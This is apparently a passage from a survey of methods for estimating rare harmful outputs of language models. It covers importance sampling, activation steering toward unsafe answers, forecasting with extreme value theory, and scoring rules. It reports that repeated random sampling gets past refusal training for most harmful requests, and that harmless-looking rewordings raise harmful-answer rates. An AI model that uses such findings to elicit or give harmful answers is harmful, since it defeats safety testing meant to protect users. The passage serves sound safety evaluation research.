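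Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable prompt and returns zero. QLD tends to overestimate because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they may not be.

Their own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations. It fits a probability distribution to them, draws samples, and moves the samples step by step towards activations that produce the target token. This avoids both the search through prompts and the assumption of independence. But the method uses the fitted distribution as the nominal distribution, so any error in the fit carries over to the estimate, as it does with the traffic models.

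Parulekar and Liu also propose a score for estimates that may be zero. For a true probability $\mu$ and an estimate $\hat\mu$, the penalty is

$$\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} \frac{t-\mu}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and values of $\alpha$ above 1.5 penalize underestimates more than overestimates. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = \mu/100$, for example, the penalty is about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6 for one ten times too low and 95 for an estimate of zero. Under absolute error, an estimate of zero scores better than a modest overestimate, as happened in the rarest test of Accelerated Policy Evaluation.

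The best method depends on how errors are penalized. When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal, splitting beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD could do better if the penalty for underestimates were much larger, because it mostly overestimates.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fix the prompt and study the randomness in the answer. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely token. With ordinary random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

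Their proposal is an unsafe version of the same model. They compute the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. This method, called activation steering, requires no training. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they also mix in the original model's probabilities at every token and switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They choose the multiple, the mixing weight and the switching point by minimizing the cross-entropy objective on a tenth of the requests, and use the same values for every request.

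Every token after the switch has weight 1, so long answers need not have very uneven weights. But the rest of the answer stays random, so the square-root rule is the best way to alter the opening, as in the one-step problem. No choice of opening distribution removes all the variance.

In the experiments, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 answers, while 500 answers from plain sampling would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most when the fault was rare.

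These checks do not cover much rarer harmful answers. The reference estimates came from 10,000 plain answers per request, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which none of those answers was harmful. The paper reports far smaller probabilities, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for the model Phi-4, but no plain sample could confirm them. If steering produces only some kinds of harmful answer, these estimates could be much too low.

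When another model reworded that request in 25 harmless-looking ways, the highest estimate was $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$, 300 million times higher than for the original. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produce harmful answers more readily, but it could not show whether the original request was as safe as estimated.

Another language model judges which answers are harmful, and its mistakes limit the accuracy of the estimate. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, the estimated probability of a harmful answer would be about 0.001 even if the sampler were perfect and no answers were harmful.

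### From tested prompts to future ones

A company can test only a small fraction of the prompts its users will send. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts for which the chance of a harmful answer exceeds $\tau$. If prompts arrive independently, the probability that at least one of $n$ prompts is that dangerous is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - F(\tau)\bigr)^n.$$

If the probability $F(\tau)$ that a prompt exceeds the threshold $\tau$ is 0.001, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Estimating $F(\tau)$ is hard when the threshold is so high that no tested prompt exceeds it.

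Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, handle this case with extreme value theory, which predicts the largest values in a big sample from the upper end of a smaller one. In every setting they tried, they could predict how often such dangerous prompts would occur. An alternative that assumes a log-normal distribution gave forecasts that were far too low. Small errors in the worst prompts' probabilities can cause large errors in the forecast of how often those prompts occur. If doubling $\tau$ cuts the share of prompts above it tenfold, a method that underestimates the worst prompts' probabilities by a factor of two will underestimate their frequency by a factor of ten.

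The method needs the probability of harm for each tested prompt. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead, because sampling took too much computation. This gives only a lower bound, since a model can express the same harmful content in many ways. Angell and colleagues replaced it with their own estimates, which gave reliable forecasts on 7,725 reworded requests. The test was fairly easy because they used 30% of the requests to predict the other 70%, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups.

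### Longer tasks

None of these language-model experiments estimates the failure rate of an agent that takes many steps. Wu and Hilton study a single output token, as do Parulekar and Liu. Angell and colleagues study complete answers, but only to single messages and only from models that do not reason before answering.

Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer conversations that multiplies the weights of all the model's replies. The formula requires a simulated user to write the messages between those replies. If the tester leaves the simulated user's probabilities unchanged, they cancel out of the weight, but the estimate then depends on how realistic the simulated user is.

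When an agent runs programs or visits websites, its next state depends on what they return as well as on the tokens it writes. If those results are random and the tester cannot control them, changing how the agent's tokens are sampled cannot remove all the variance from the estimate.
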